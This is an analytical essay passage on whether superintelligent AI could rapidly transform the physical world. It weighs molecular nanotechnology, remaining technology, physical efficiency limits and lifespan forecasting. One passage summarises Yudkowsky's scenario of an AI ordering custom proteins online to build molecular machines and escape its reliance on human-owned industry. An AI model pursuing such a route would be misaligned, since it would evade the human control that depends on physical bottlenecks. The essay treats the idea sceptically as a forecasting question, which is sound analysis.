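A device that contains a billion atoms and can place a million atoms a second would take about 17 minutes to place as many atoms as it contains. If it could copy itself in that time, and every copy did the same, one device would become a kilogram of devices after 56 doublings, or about 16 hours. The forecasts of change within days are based on this kind of growth.

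The same law makes heat a problem. If the small arms waste the same share of their energy as the large ones, each kilogram of them also gives off a million times as much heat. A nanofactory would therefore have to waste very little energy or run well below its top speed.

Most of what people now call nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at very small scales, where materials can have unusual properties. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) puts US federal funding for this research from 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are strong and useful, but they don't build anything. Drexler renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid the confusion, and the billions spent on nanomaterials are little evidence that a nanofactory is close.

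### Getting round the existing economy

The fastest takeoff scenarios for the physical world, including Cotra's fast view and the highest growth rates Yudkowsky accepted, assume molecular nanotechnology or something equally fast.

Without molecular nanotechnology, an AI with a brilliant design would have to wait for mines, chip factories and power stations that humans own. Yudkowsky has suggested that it could order custom-made proteins over the internet, with delivery in about three days, and use them to make the first crude molecular machines. Those machines would make better ones, and the AI would no longer need conventional industry.

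His 2008 essay *Total Nano Domination* explains why this would matter. However good Engelbart's software became, his team still had to buy chips and electricity from other companies and couldn't improve either. A molecular factory could take raw materials from its surroundings and build its own solar cells. Each improvement would then help the same project make the next one, and the project could pull ahead of everyone else.

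Yudkowsky is more doubtful about this than the essay's title suggests. He points out that a machine might make 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. Even at 99 per cent, the number of machines can grow no faster than the supply of those chips, so producing a kilogram in sixteen hours requires the last 1 per cent too. Rival countries would probably develop self-copying machines in stages and at about the same time, rather than one country suddenly having them. A reader added that the first such machine would almost certainly work only under carefully controlled conditions.

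Owning the machines would also not be enough, because someone has to design what they make. Yudkowsky found the assumptions in *Nanosystems* properly cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail at once, visibly and without side effects. Even programmers, who control every bit in a computer, spend an enormous amount of time finding out why their programs don't work.

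The essay also uses nanotechnology to make computers. Yudkowsky imagines that nanofactories already exist when one group first runs simulated human researchers on a computer. Nanocomputers might run them at 10,000 times human speed, giving them more than a year to improve themselves in each hour. A one-day lead over rival groups could then become decisive, though he did not expect events to go this way. Nanofactories would thus remove the limit on computing power as well as the delay in building things. A forecaster who uses them for both purposes makes two premises depend on one unproven technology.

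### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who worked on nanotubes, thought assemblers were physically impossible and gave two reasons in a 2001 article. The first is the "fat fingers" problem. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold all the atoms near the reaction site, and there isn't room for that many fingers when the fingers are themselves made of atoms. The second is the "sticky fingers" problem, which is that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

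Drexler answered in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange in December 2003. He said he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. He argued that fingers can't be necessary, because enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) carry out precise chemistry without them.

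Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that they work in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel, a silicon crystal or most of the other materials modern technology needs. Enzyme-like control without water, he said, would require inventing a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, and he proposed to add control over position. In a letter the following June, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that some scientists shared Smalley's conclusion but that he had found none who would defend the claim about water.

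Smalley's last and best argument was that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way the builder wants. He had seen no convincing reason to think that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. That is a much weaker claim than impossibility, and only experiments can test it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the fat and sticky fingers objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not to self-copying. A machine that overcame those objections would still need a way to make all its own parts before it could copy itself.

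Three years later, at Congress's request, the National Research Council assessed whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, could work as a way of manufacturing. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that it could for materials and fairly simple devices. Drexler's more ambitious machines would need very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy to make large objects. The committee found that his arguments used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict how far real machines would meet those conditions. The tools to build the machines did not exist, and showing that a structure would be stable does not explain how to make it.

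The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. The comparison is favorable to Drexler because Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite came 54 years after his paper. The committee also calculated that if the smallest features chip factories can make kept halving about every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or the mid-2040s.

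### What living cells prove

A bacterium is a self-copying factory made of molecular machines. Under good conditions, some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, close to the 17 minutes in the earlier calculation. They do this at ordinary temperatures with soft, constantly jostled parts. Any general argument that molecular machinery can't copy itself quickly is therefore wrong.

Living cells are only a partial proof that a nanofactory could work. They make proteins, wood, shell and bone, but not jet engines or computer chips, and they can't switch to a completely different product when someone sends them a new file. Yudkowsky also warns that self-copying isn't necessarily easy to engineer just because it is common in nature, since it is common there because whatever copies itself spreads.

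Biology may be capable of more than Smalley allowed. The National Research Council gives examples of enzymes that work at high temperatures and pressures, and of proteins that biologists have modified to bind explosives, which no natural protein evolved to do. Defenders of nanotechnology add that machines held together by the strong bonds in diamond should be much tougher than proteins, whose folded shape depends on weak forces. This is good reason to think better materials than protein exist, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a working machine from them.

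In 2003, Drexler proposed a route that started from biology. Engineers would use self-assembly to make simple molecular machines that work in liquid. These would give them some control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build machines that control reactions more precisely. The first stage is plausible, since researchers can already fold DNA into boxes and other shapes, but the later stages have no example in nature to follow.

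### The trouble with diamond

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, investigated how far research had got towards "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material (*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, 2023). Diamond is attractive because it is stiff and strong. The Nanofactory Collaboration chose it too, and planned to have large numbers of molecular tools working in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

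Nearly everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. One of its papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then pulling your hand away, which may bring the brick with it. With germanium in its tip, the simulated tool failed to leave its carbon behind four times out of five, although it succeeded every time in a later, more detailed simulation. Two of the tools would also fuse if they touched, which is a problem for a factory that needs vast numbers of them.

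Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. In ten months, his group got just a few blurred images of the diamond surface, and without good images nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. He switched to silicon, which is far easier to clean and repair. titotal concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

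Enthusiasts were much too optimistic about molecular nanotechnology for a long time. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010 and reported that Drexler's rough guess was 2015. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) expected it to be helping people overcome disease and live longer by the 2020s. These misses are a good reason to distrust the same people's sense of how hard the problem is. They are weaker evidence about what superintelligent AI could do, because the forecasts were all about research by humans, who had less money for it than they wanted.

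### What laboratories had built by 2026

The experiments have improved since titotal wrote. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, worked on mechanosynthesis for years and published mostly patents. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a CBN researcher, announced the company's first experimental paper in August 2025. A second paper described how the team removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface.

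In May 2026 the company reported placing carbon atoms in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a reactive gap. They brought the gap up to a tool molecule that carried a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. The carbon bonded to the silicon and detached from the tool when they pulled the surface away. They repeated this to draw an X out of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also added carbon to carbon, making chains of four atoms.

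A single pair landed in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts. The hardest step, which completed two four-atom chains side by side, worked in 27 of 32.

This result settles part of the old argument by showing that a tool can release its carbon, so sticky fingers are not a universal obstacle, and that the reaction needs no water. The tool is a small diamond-like cage containing a germanium atom, much like the tools in the earlier simulations. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who led the Nanofactory Collaboration, co-wrote the paper with others, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* credits them with contributing to its ideas. Smalley's list of workable reactions is still short, though. On silicon that the team had not prepared in this way, the same kind of tool gave a wide mixture of products, so pushing molecules together was not enough by itself. The method depends on the one combination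 of tool, carbon and surface that the team found to work.

The experiment is a long way from a nanofactory. At 93 per cent reliability, only about one run in 1,000 would complete 100 placements without a mistake. A machine of a billion atoms would need an error rate nearer to one in a billion, or a way to find and repair its mistakes. The team approached each target in tiny steps, took an image after each step and used a fresh tool molecule for each pair of carbon atoms. Even at one perfect placement a minute, placing a billion atoms two at a time would take about 950 years. The experiment ran at 4 kelvin, or −269°C, and used a microscope many billions of times heavier than anything it made.

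Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) reports that researchers used electron beams to shift columns of atoms inside a solid crystal. Unlike Cowie and colleagues' method, this one controls atoms below the surface, but it rearranges a crystal that already exists.

Damian Allis, a chemist at the company, said he had worked on the theory for over 22 years before he could report experiments like these. Future Timeline (2026), which quotes him, notes that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that applications remain distant. The dates of the papers are a poor guide to how quickly the field is moving. Only nine months passed between the company's first experimental paper and its carbon patterns, but both followed years of unpublished work.

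### What a million superintelligences could add

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who surveyed AI researchers about bottlenecks, replied to titotal that what matters is whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, not how fast humans do research. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that some extremely powerful machine of this kind would appear, but only about 5 per cent that it would be made of diamond-like material. There are so many possible materials that an adequate one should be easier to find than the best one.

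titotal agreed with more of this than the essay might suggest, and put the chance that physics allows some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium above 95 per cent. The disagreement was about laboratories. If the AIs rely on human technicians, titotal argued, the work goes at a human pace, and if they want an automated laboratory, somebody has to build it first, without nanotechnology. That would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligences with a cooperative country at their disposal could do it in a year or two. Both described their figures as guesses.

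titotal's 60 years shouldn't be set directly against Kokotajlo's few, since it assumes research at today's rate. To finish 60 years of work in six months, AI would have to make all of it 120 times as fast. If just 5 per cent of the work consists of experiments and construction that nobody can hurry, that part alone takes three years. AI would remove some of those experiments by choosing better ones, and Moriarty expects machine learning to take over slow jobs such as sharpening a microscope's tip. But the diamond project failed because of something no simulation had warned about, and a new field is likely to contain more surprises of that sort. A nanofactory within several years of superintelligence seems possible. One within days or weeks would require almost everything to work the first time.

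### Without nanotechnology

If nanofactories turn out to be impossible, or just very slow to develop, the forecasts that fail are those in which the physical world changes beyond recognition within weeks. By most of the estimates in the previous section, robots and automated factories would take months or years to double. The argument that AI can rapidly improve its own software is unaffected, and so is MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for a century of progress in a decade.

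Biotechnology might be faster for some products. Cells already copy themselves, so a laboratory that has designed a useful microbe can grow tonnes of it within days or weeks, given tanks and food. For the 40-year-old hoping for a longer life, this may matter more than nanofactories would, because many medicines are proteins or other molecules that cells can make. But making a drug quickly by either method wouldn't show whether it is safe to take for 20 years.

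Molecular nanotechnology could matter even if its machines never copied themselves. Cowie and colleagues hope that atomically precise methods will lead to faster and more efficient electronics. Machines that could make such chips in quantity would give AI more computing power, and the chip industry would have a reason to pay for the machines.

Robots, cells and nanofactories are all ways of making things quickly. They bring centuries of progress only if centuries' worth of useful technology remains to be discovered.

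## How much technology is left to discover

If everything still undiscovered amounted to only 50 years of progress at the old pace, AI that worked ten times as fast would discover it all in five years. AI that worked a thousand times as fast would take under three weeks, after which more speed would add nothing.

The fast forecast assumes that many possible, valuable and reachable technologies will still be undiscovered when AI takes over research. A technology is possible if physics and the available materials allow it. It is valuable if people would be much better off with it, even after paying for it. It is reachable if AI could develop it mostly by thinking and running short experiments. A technology must meet all three conditions to contribute to a hard takeoff. Physicists can already turn other metals into gold in particle accelerators, for instance, but this isn't valuable because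 it costs far more than the gold is worth.

Reversible computing is a less obvious case.

Ordinary chips discard information at nearly every step. For example, one common type of logic gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so a 0 doesn't reveal what the inputs were. Physics sets a minimum amount of heat for every bit a computer erases. It sets no such minimum for a computer that keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so such a computer seems physically possible. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes this approach as the only way round the limit.

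Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an H100, a leading AI chip at the time, cost $30,000 to buy and about $3,000 to power for five years. A chip that used no electricity would have saved only 9 per cent of the total. Saving electricity matters more where it is scarce, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect power to be one of the limits on training runs once those runs have grown another 10,000-fold.

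Nobody knows whether reversible logic can be made practical. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for AI chips, calls it a long-term prospect with immense practical hurdles. One company's design needs a resonator 34 micrometres across, which takes up as much chip area as about 90,000 transistors on an H100. AI might come up with something much smaller, but someone would still have to build and test it.

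### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The result would be technological maturity, a state in which people have developed nearly every important technology that physics allows.

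The conjecture is about capabilities, so it can be true even if some possible machines are never built. For example, jets already let people cross an ocean in a day, whether or not anyone also builds a fast airship. The entry *Technological completion conjecture* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a looser version that covers every technological capability physics allows. That version is harder to believe, because some capabilities, such as folding napkins underwater by machine, may never interest anyone enough to develop them.

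Bostrom names two ways even his own version could be false. Some important capability might be too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do, perhaps because every government bans it permanently. He thinks neglected technologies will usually be developed anyway, since better instruments and understanding eventually make them easy.

The conjecture gives no dates or quantities. It would be true even if maturity took 100,000 years, or if only three important capabilities were left to find. A forecaster who expects AI to bring technological maturity within a decade therefore needs separate evidence about how fast research will go and how much is left to discover.

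Bostrom suggests finding out what remains through what Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. Drexler's nanofactory is the best-known example. This method can identify more possible technologies, but it can't show how long they would take to develop.

### Distance to the physical limits

For some technologies, we can calculate how much better they could get. The minimum heat for erasing a bit is called Landauer's limit, and it gives a rough figure for computer chips:

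1. At room temperature (300 kelvin), erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. That is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.
2. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so each one takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. This is 250 million times the minimum for one bit.
3. But each operation erases many bits. If we scale up Ho and colleagues' estimate for a simple 4-bit multiplier, a 16-bit one switches about 480 transistors. If each switch erases one bit, the room for improvement falls to about 500,000-fold.
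4. A switch that used only the minimum energy would make too many errors. Reliable switches need 10 to 100 times as much, which leaves an improvement of 5,000- to 50,000-fold.
5. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues include this, along with a wide range for the number of switches, and their central estimate is about 200-fold. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way.

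The energy efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years, so a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years at that pace. Newer chips are not much closer to the limit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip at a peak of about 25 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, and Ho and colleagues' limit for 4-bit operations is about 190 times higher. There is more energy to save outside the arithmetic. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a whole system's energy use as 10 to 100 trillionths of a joule per operation, compared with 0.1 to 5 for the logic alone.

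Ho and colleagues' 200-fold figure applies only to conventional digital chips and leaves out analogue, optical and reversible computers, whereas Landauer's limit covers any computer that erases information, whatever it is made of. *The future of growth* (Magnus Vinding, 2020) quotes a calculation based on a looser physical limit, in which a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could outperform current computers by 40 powers of ten. Its matter would have to be at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the calculation is almost no guide to what anyone could build.

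Other technologies have little room left to improve. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, points out that electric motors are already about 90 per cent efficient and the best solar panels more than 40 per cent. Because efficiency can't exceed 100 per cent, motors can improve by at most about 11 per cent, and the best panels can become at most two and a half times as efficient.

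These calculations cover only improvements to things we already know how to do. In the 19th century, telegraph signals along overhead wires already travelled at a good fraction of the speed of light. An engineer looking only at that limit would have concluded that communication had little left to gain, and would have missed the telephone, television and the internet. Still, the jump in speed from horseback messengers to the telegraph can't happen again. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* makes the same point about large steps in general, while accepting that much progress remains possible elsewhere.

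### What evolution has already built

Anything a living thing does is known to be possible without a calculation to prove it. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and, by Sharma's figures, does 50 to 5,000 times as much computation per joule as AI chips do in practice. The range is wide because researchers disagree about what counts as an operation in a brain. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person uses by adulthood. Both figures suggest that far better computers and learning methods are possible.

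Evolution also missed many things that physics allows, such as the radio, because it keeps a change only if the change helps an organism survive or reproduce at the time. Its products are therefore a lower bound on what is possible.

But an example in nature doesn't show that it can be copied. People watched birds for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane, and the design that worked had fixed wings and a propeller. Bowhead whales can live for about 200 years, so a mammal's body can last that long, but we would still need to learn much more to make a human body do the same.

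### Counting combinations

New technologies often combine old ones. A thousand known components can form about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 8 trillion groups of five, and each new component adds about half a million more groups of three. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that because potential ideas multiply like this, growth depends more on our capacity to turn them into something usable than on the supply of ideas. If that's right, AI could provide the missing capacity.

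Most of these combinations are probably worthless. A toaster, a violin and a fishing net, for example, don't make a useful machine. If one in a billion of the 8 trillion groups of five were valuable, there would be about 8,000 inventions to find. If one in a thousand trillion were, there would probably be none. We don't know the fraction, so we can't judge the value of what remains from the count alone. Many useful combinations would also do the same job, such as opening a tin, so each additional one would add little.

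Searching every combination wouldn't work either. An AI that judged a million per second would get through the groups of five in about three months, but the groups of ten would take more than 8 billion years. It would need to understand the components well enough to ignore nearly all the combinations.

### Have we already found the best things?

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century after 1870 was a one-off. Homes gained electricity, running water and indoor toilets, and a country can make that change only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and passengers today fly no faster. Gordon accepts that invention has continued, but he argues that later inventions, including most of what computers have brought, changed daily life less.

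His argument is strongest for needs that people in rich countries have already met. A better tap can't do as much good as the first clean water supply. But many people still get cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and preventing or curing these diseases would be very valuable, if anyone can find a way. Slower growth could mean that the remaining inventions are worth less, or that they are just as valuable but harder for human researchers to reach. Growth statistics can't easily distinguish these explanations, and AI would help a lot if the second is right but much less if the first is.

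The science journalist John Horgan made a similar claim about knowledge in *The End of Science* (1996). He argued that evolution, relativity, quantum mechanics and the structure of DNA were discoveries nobody could make again, and that scientists would mostly be filling in details from then on. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that most of the great underlying principles of physics were already firmly established, but Einstein published special relativity 11 years later. Horgan could still be right, because the list of fundamental laws may well be finite.

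Even if he is right, technology could keep advancing for a long time. Physicists had most of the basic laws of quantum mechanics by about 1930, but the transistor came in 1947 and the laser in 1960. Medicine depends even less on new fundamental laws, since the hard part is working out what known chemistry does inside a body.

### Growth that can't go on

*The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, starts from the opposite worry, that today's growth is too fast to last. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would reach about 3 × 10^70 times its current size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Energy would limit growth sooner, because energy use growing by 2.3 per cent a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within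 2,500 years.

Karnofsky concludes that growth will eventually stagnate, collapse or explode. Explosive growth would reach the limits too, but sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20.

One reply is that growth measures value, which can increase without using more atoms. Cato Unbound's *How Markets Create Value* (2021) cites the economist Thomas Sowell's remark that cavemen had the same natural resources as we do. Karnofsky responds in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that if a single experience were worth 10^71 times today's world economy, a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it would be worth as much as everything the world now produces, which he finds implausible. *This can go on pt 2* replies that if our intuitions conflict with large long-run growth, we should distrust the intuitions.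 It also defends the possibility of a "simmer", in which growth slows over the coming millennia but stays significant.

Karnofsky's argument shows that growth need not stay steady. But it gives no reason to expect explosive growth rather than stagnation, which is roughly what would follow if Gordon were right. It also has little bearing on the next lifetime. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would grow only about 3.3-fold in 60 years, far below any limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy.

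### Why past discoveries are a poor guide

Statisticians can estimate the chance that their next observation will be of a kind they haven't seen yet. Irving John Good, who wrote the 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines, published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose someone nets 1,000 butterflies at random, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent.

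This doesn't work for technology, because researchers don't pick ideas at random. They try the ones that look easiest and most promising, so what they have found is a biased sample of what exists. The ideas available to try also change as they go. The laser, for example, made thousands of inventions possible that nobody could have attempted before.

The rate of discovery has also changed too much to extrapolate with confidence. Karnofsky notes that Isaac Asimov's chronology of science begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. A forecaster in 1500 who projected the past rate forward would have predicted far too few discoveries. Slowdowns can mislead forecasters too. Oil production seemed to peak in the 1970s, but horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing later started a new period of growth, as The New Atlantis notes in a discussion of Vaclav Smil's work.

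This uncertainty affects the fast forecast much more than the steady one. Suppose the remaining stock of reachable technology could be worth 30, 300 or 3,000 years of progress at the old pace, and that research keeps up its speed until the stock runs out. Over the next 30 years, the world would then get this much progress:

| Remaining stock, in years of progress | At the old pace | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast |
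|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 300 | 30 years | 300 years | 300 years |
| 3,000 | 30 years | 300 years | 3,000 years |

The steady forecast is the same in every row because it uses only the part of the stock closest to what people already know. With research a hundred times as fast, the takeoff forecast varies a hundredfold across the rows, even if everyone agrees on how fast AI can work. In reality, progress would probably slow before the stock ran out, so a stock of only 30 years would lower the steady forecast too.

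The table also treats all progress as interchangeable, and for the 40-year-old it isn't.

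## How medical progress is projected without a takeoff

Better batteries and spacecraft would do little to lengthen a 40-year-old's life. Demographers forecast lifespan almost entirely from past death rates, without trying to guess which diseases researchers will cure.

### From past death rates to future ones

The most widely used method is the Lee-Carter model, which Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992. Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*, write it as

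log m_x(t) = a_x + b_x × k(t) + ε_x(t)

Here m_x(t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and log is the natural logarithm. The other terms are:

- a_x, the age pattern: the average of the logged death rate at age x over all the past years in the data.
- k(t), the time index: one number per year, which falls as death rates fall.
- b_x, the sensitivity: how much the logged death rate at age x changes when k changes by 1.
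- ε_x(t), the error: whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

To make a forecast, the demographer extends k in a straight line. Each future year adds the average yearly change in the past, called the drift:

d = [k(T) − k(1)] / (T − 1)

where T is the number of years of data. Suppose k fell from 6 to −6 over 41 years of data. The drift is then −12/40, or −0.3 a year. If b is 0.05 at age 70, the logged death rate at that age falls by 0.015 a year, which means the death rate itself falls by about 1.5 per cent. A 70-year-old's risk of dying within the year would go from 2 per cent now to about 1.3 per cent in 30 years.

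Only the first and last values of k affect the drift. The central forecast would be the same whether the years between brought one great breakthrough or hundreds of small ones. The margin of error comes from how irregularly k moved in the past, so it doesn't allow for a kind of change that has never happened.

The model also keeps b fixed, although progress has been shifting towards older people. *Stochastic frailty models for modeling and forecasting mortality* (2021) notes that Lee-Carter forecasts tend to underestimate gains because death rates in old age have been falling faster and faster in many countries. The United Nations instead forecasts life expectancy first, with a separate statistical model, and then uses Lee-Carter to find the death rates at each age that would produce it.

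### What official forecasters expect

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) assumes that American death rates will change at roughly their 2010–2019 pace until 2028 and then fall at their 1950–2019 average pace. In its May 2026 projections, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) assumes that the annual improvement in death rates will settle at 1.1 per cent for everyone up to the age of 90. Past trends and expert opinion informed that figure. NDTV's *65 year olds will outnumber those under 18 by 2080* reports the UN's global projection for 2054, and Our World in Data's *Life expectancy, including UN projections* has the one for 2100. The Brussels Times' *Europe's population set to shrink by 11.7% by 2100* gives the European Commission's figures.

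| Population | Life expectancy at birth | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| World | 73.3 (2024) | 77.4 in 2054, 81.7 in 2100 |
| United States | 79.0 (2026) | 82.3 in 2056 |
| European Union | 81.5 (2024) | Possibly over 90 for women and 86 for men by 2100 |
| UK women | 83.3 (2024) | 88.3 in 2074 |
| UK men | 79.4 (2024) | 85.0 in 2074 |

The American and British figures are period life expectancies, which assume that death rates stay at a single year's levels throughout a person's life. Cohort life expectancy also accounts for the later improvements that real people benefit from. A British woman aged 26 in 2026 has 58.0 years left by the period measure and 62.6 by the cohort measure.

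The ONS also publishes a high variant, in which death rates eventually fall by 1.9 per cent a year, and a low variant, in which they eventually fall by 0.5 per cent. Girls born in 2024 would live to 94.0 on average in the high variant and 87.1 in the low one. Death rates fall almost four times as fast in the high variant, but girls live only about seven years longer than in the low one.

An adult's risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If death rates halved at every age, a 70-year-old would be about as likely to die as a 63-year-old is now, so people would live about seven years longer. If death rates fall by 1.1 per cent a year, halving them takes 63 years.

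### Is the rise slowing down?

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) found in *Broken limits to life expectancy* that the highest national life expectancy had risen by three months a year for 160 years, or about 40 years in total. The Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* reports that the record for women passed from New Zealand to Norway to Japan while the pace stayed the same.

On average, life expectancy passed the ceilings experts announced during this period within five years, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*. A 1928 study put the maximum below 65, a limit that life expectancy in New Zealand had already exceeded.

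The pace has varied along this straight line, though. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, published by the French demographic institute INED, argues that progress was slower during the "cardiovascular revolution", when medicine got better at preventing and treating heart disease, than during the earlier fight against infections. Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* that worldwide gains slowed from 5.9 to 4.0 months a year between 1950 and 2010.

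*Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), by S. Jay Olshansky and co-authors, argues for a limit. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy rose by an average of only 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or about 0.22 years per year, and the gains shrank over time. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) adds that maximum lifespan did not change. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that his team had predicted in 1990 that the rise would slow early in this century, so they have a better record than most who proposed limits.

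According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, Olshansky's team thinks it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will live to 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself. The ONS expects 19.1 per cent of girls and 12.0 per cent of boys born in Britain in 2024 to reach that age. These official projections are higher than Olshansky's figures because they assume that death rates in old age will keep falling for another century.

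*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) studies people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. At that rate, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none of the generations studied reached an average of 100.

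Those methods might be too pessimistic, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already known. Lee-Carter missed by an average of 2.4 years, which is 79 per cent of the gap between its forecast for the next 20 birth years and the straight line. Its bias could therefore account for most of the slowdown it predicts. But another method missed by only 0.4 years and forecast nearly as large a slowdown, so the result is harder to dismiss as bias.

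More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five. Saving a baby adds about 80 years of life, but rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. That part of the slowdown matters little to someone already 40. In the Swiss figures, falling death rates after 60 added 0.11 years of life per birth year in the earlier generations and add 0.09 in the later ones, so the progress that matters most to a 40-year-old slows only slightly.

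Medicine could also make another advance like the cardiovascular revolution. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* points out that in the 1960s, after medicine had nearly eliminated infectious diseases as a cause of death, many people thought it had no large gains left to make. The paper suggests that better prevention and treatment of cancer and dementia could be the next such advance, and that longevity is still improving in leading regions such as northern Italy.

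### How new drugs reach patients

A mortality forecast doesn't include the work needed to keep death rates falling. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated that it takes about 13.5 years to bring a drug to market after choosing its target, which is usually a protein involved in the disease. Finding a suitable molecule and testing it in the laboratory and in animals takes the first 5.5 years.

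*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, by the trade group BIO and its partners, gives a longer time for the stages that follow:

| Stage | Share that go on to the next stage | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety, in a small group | 52% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2: first real test of whether the drug works | 29% | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3: large trials | 58% | 3.3 years |
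| Review by the regulator | 91% | 1.3 years |
| All stages | 7.9% | 10.5 years |

About one in 13 drugs that enter trials reaches approval. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) put the share at 13.8 per cent, or about one in seven, using an earlier period and a different way of tracking drugs. If the early work takes 5.5 years and the rest takes 10.5, a target that researchers choose today leads to a treatment in about 2042, when someone who is 40 now will be 56. Most of the new drugs that person could take before then are already in development.

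Drug research has also become much less productive. Jack Scannell and co-authors found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. One cause they gave is that a new drug has to improve on all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Another is that regulators become more cautious after each safety scandal and rarely relax.

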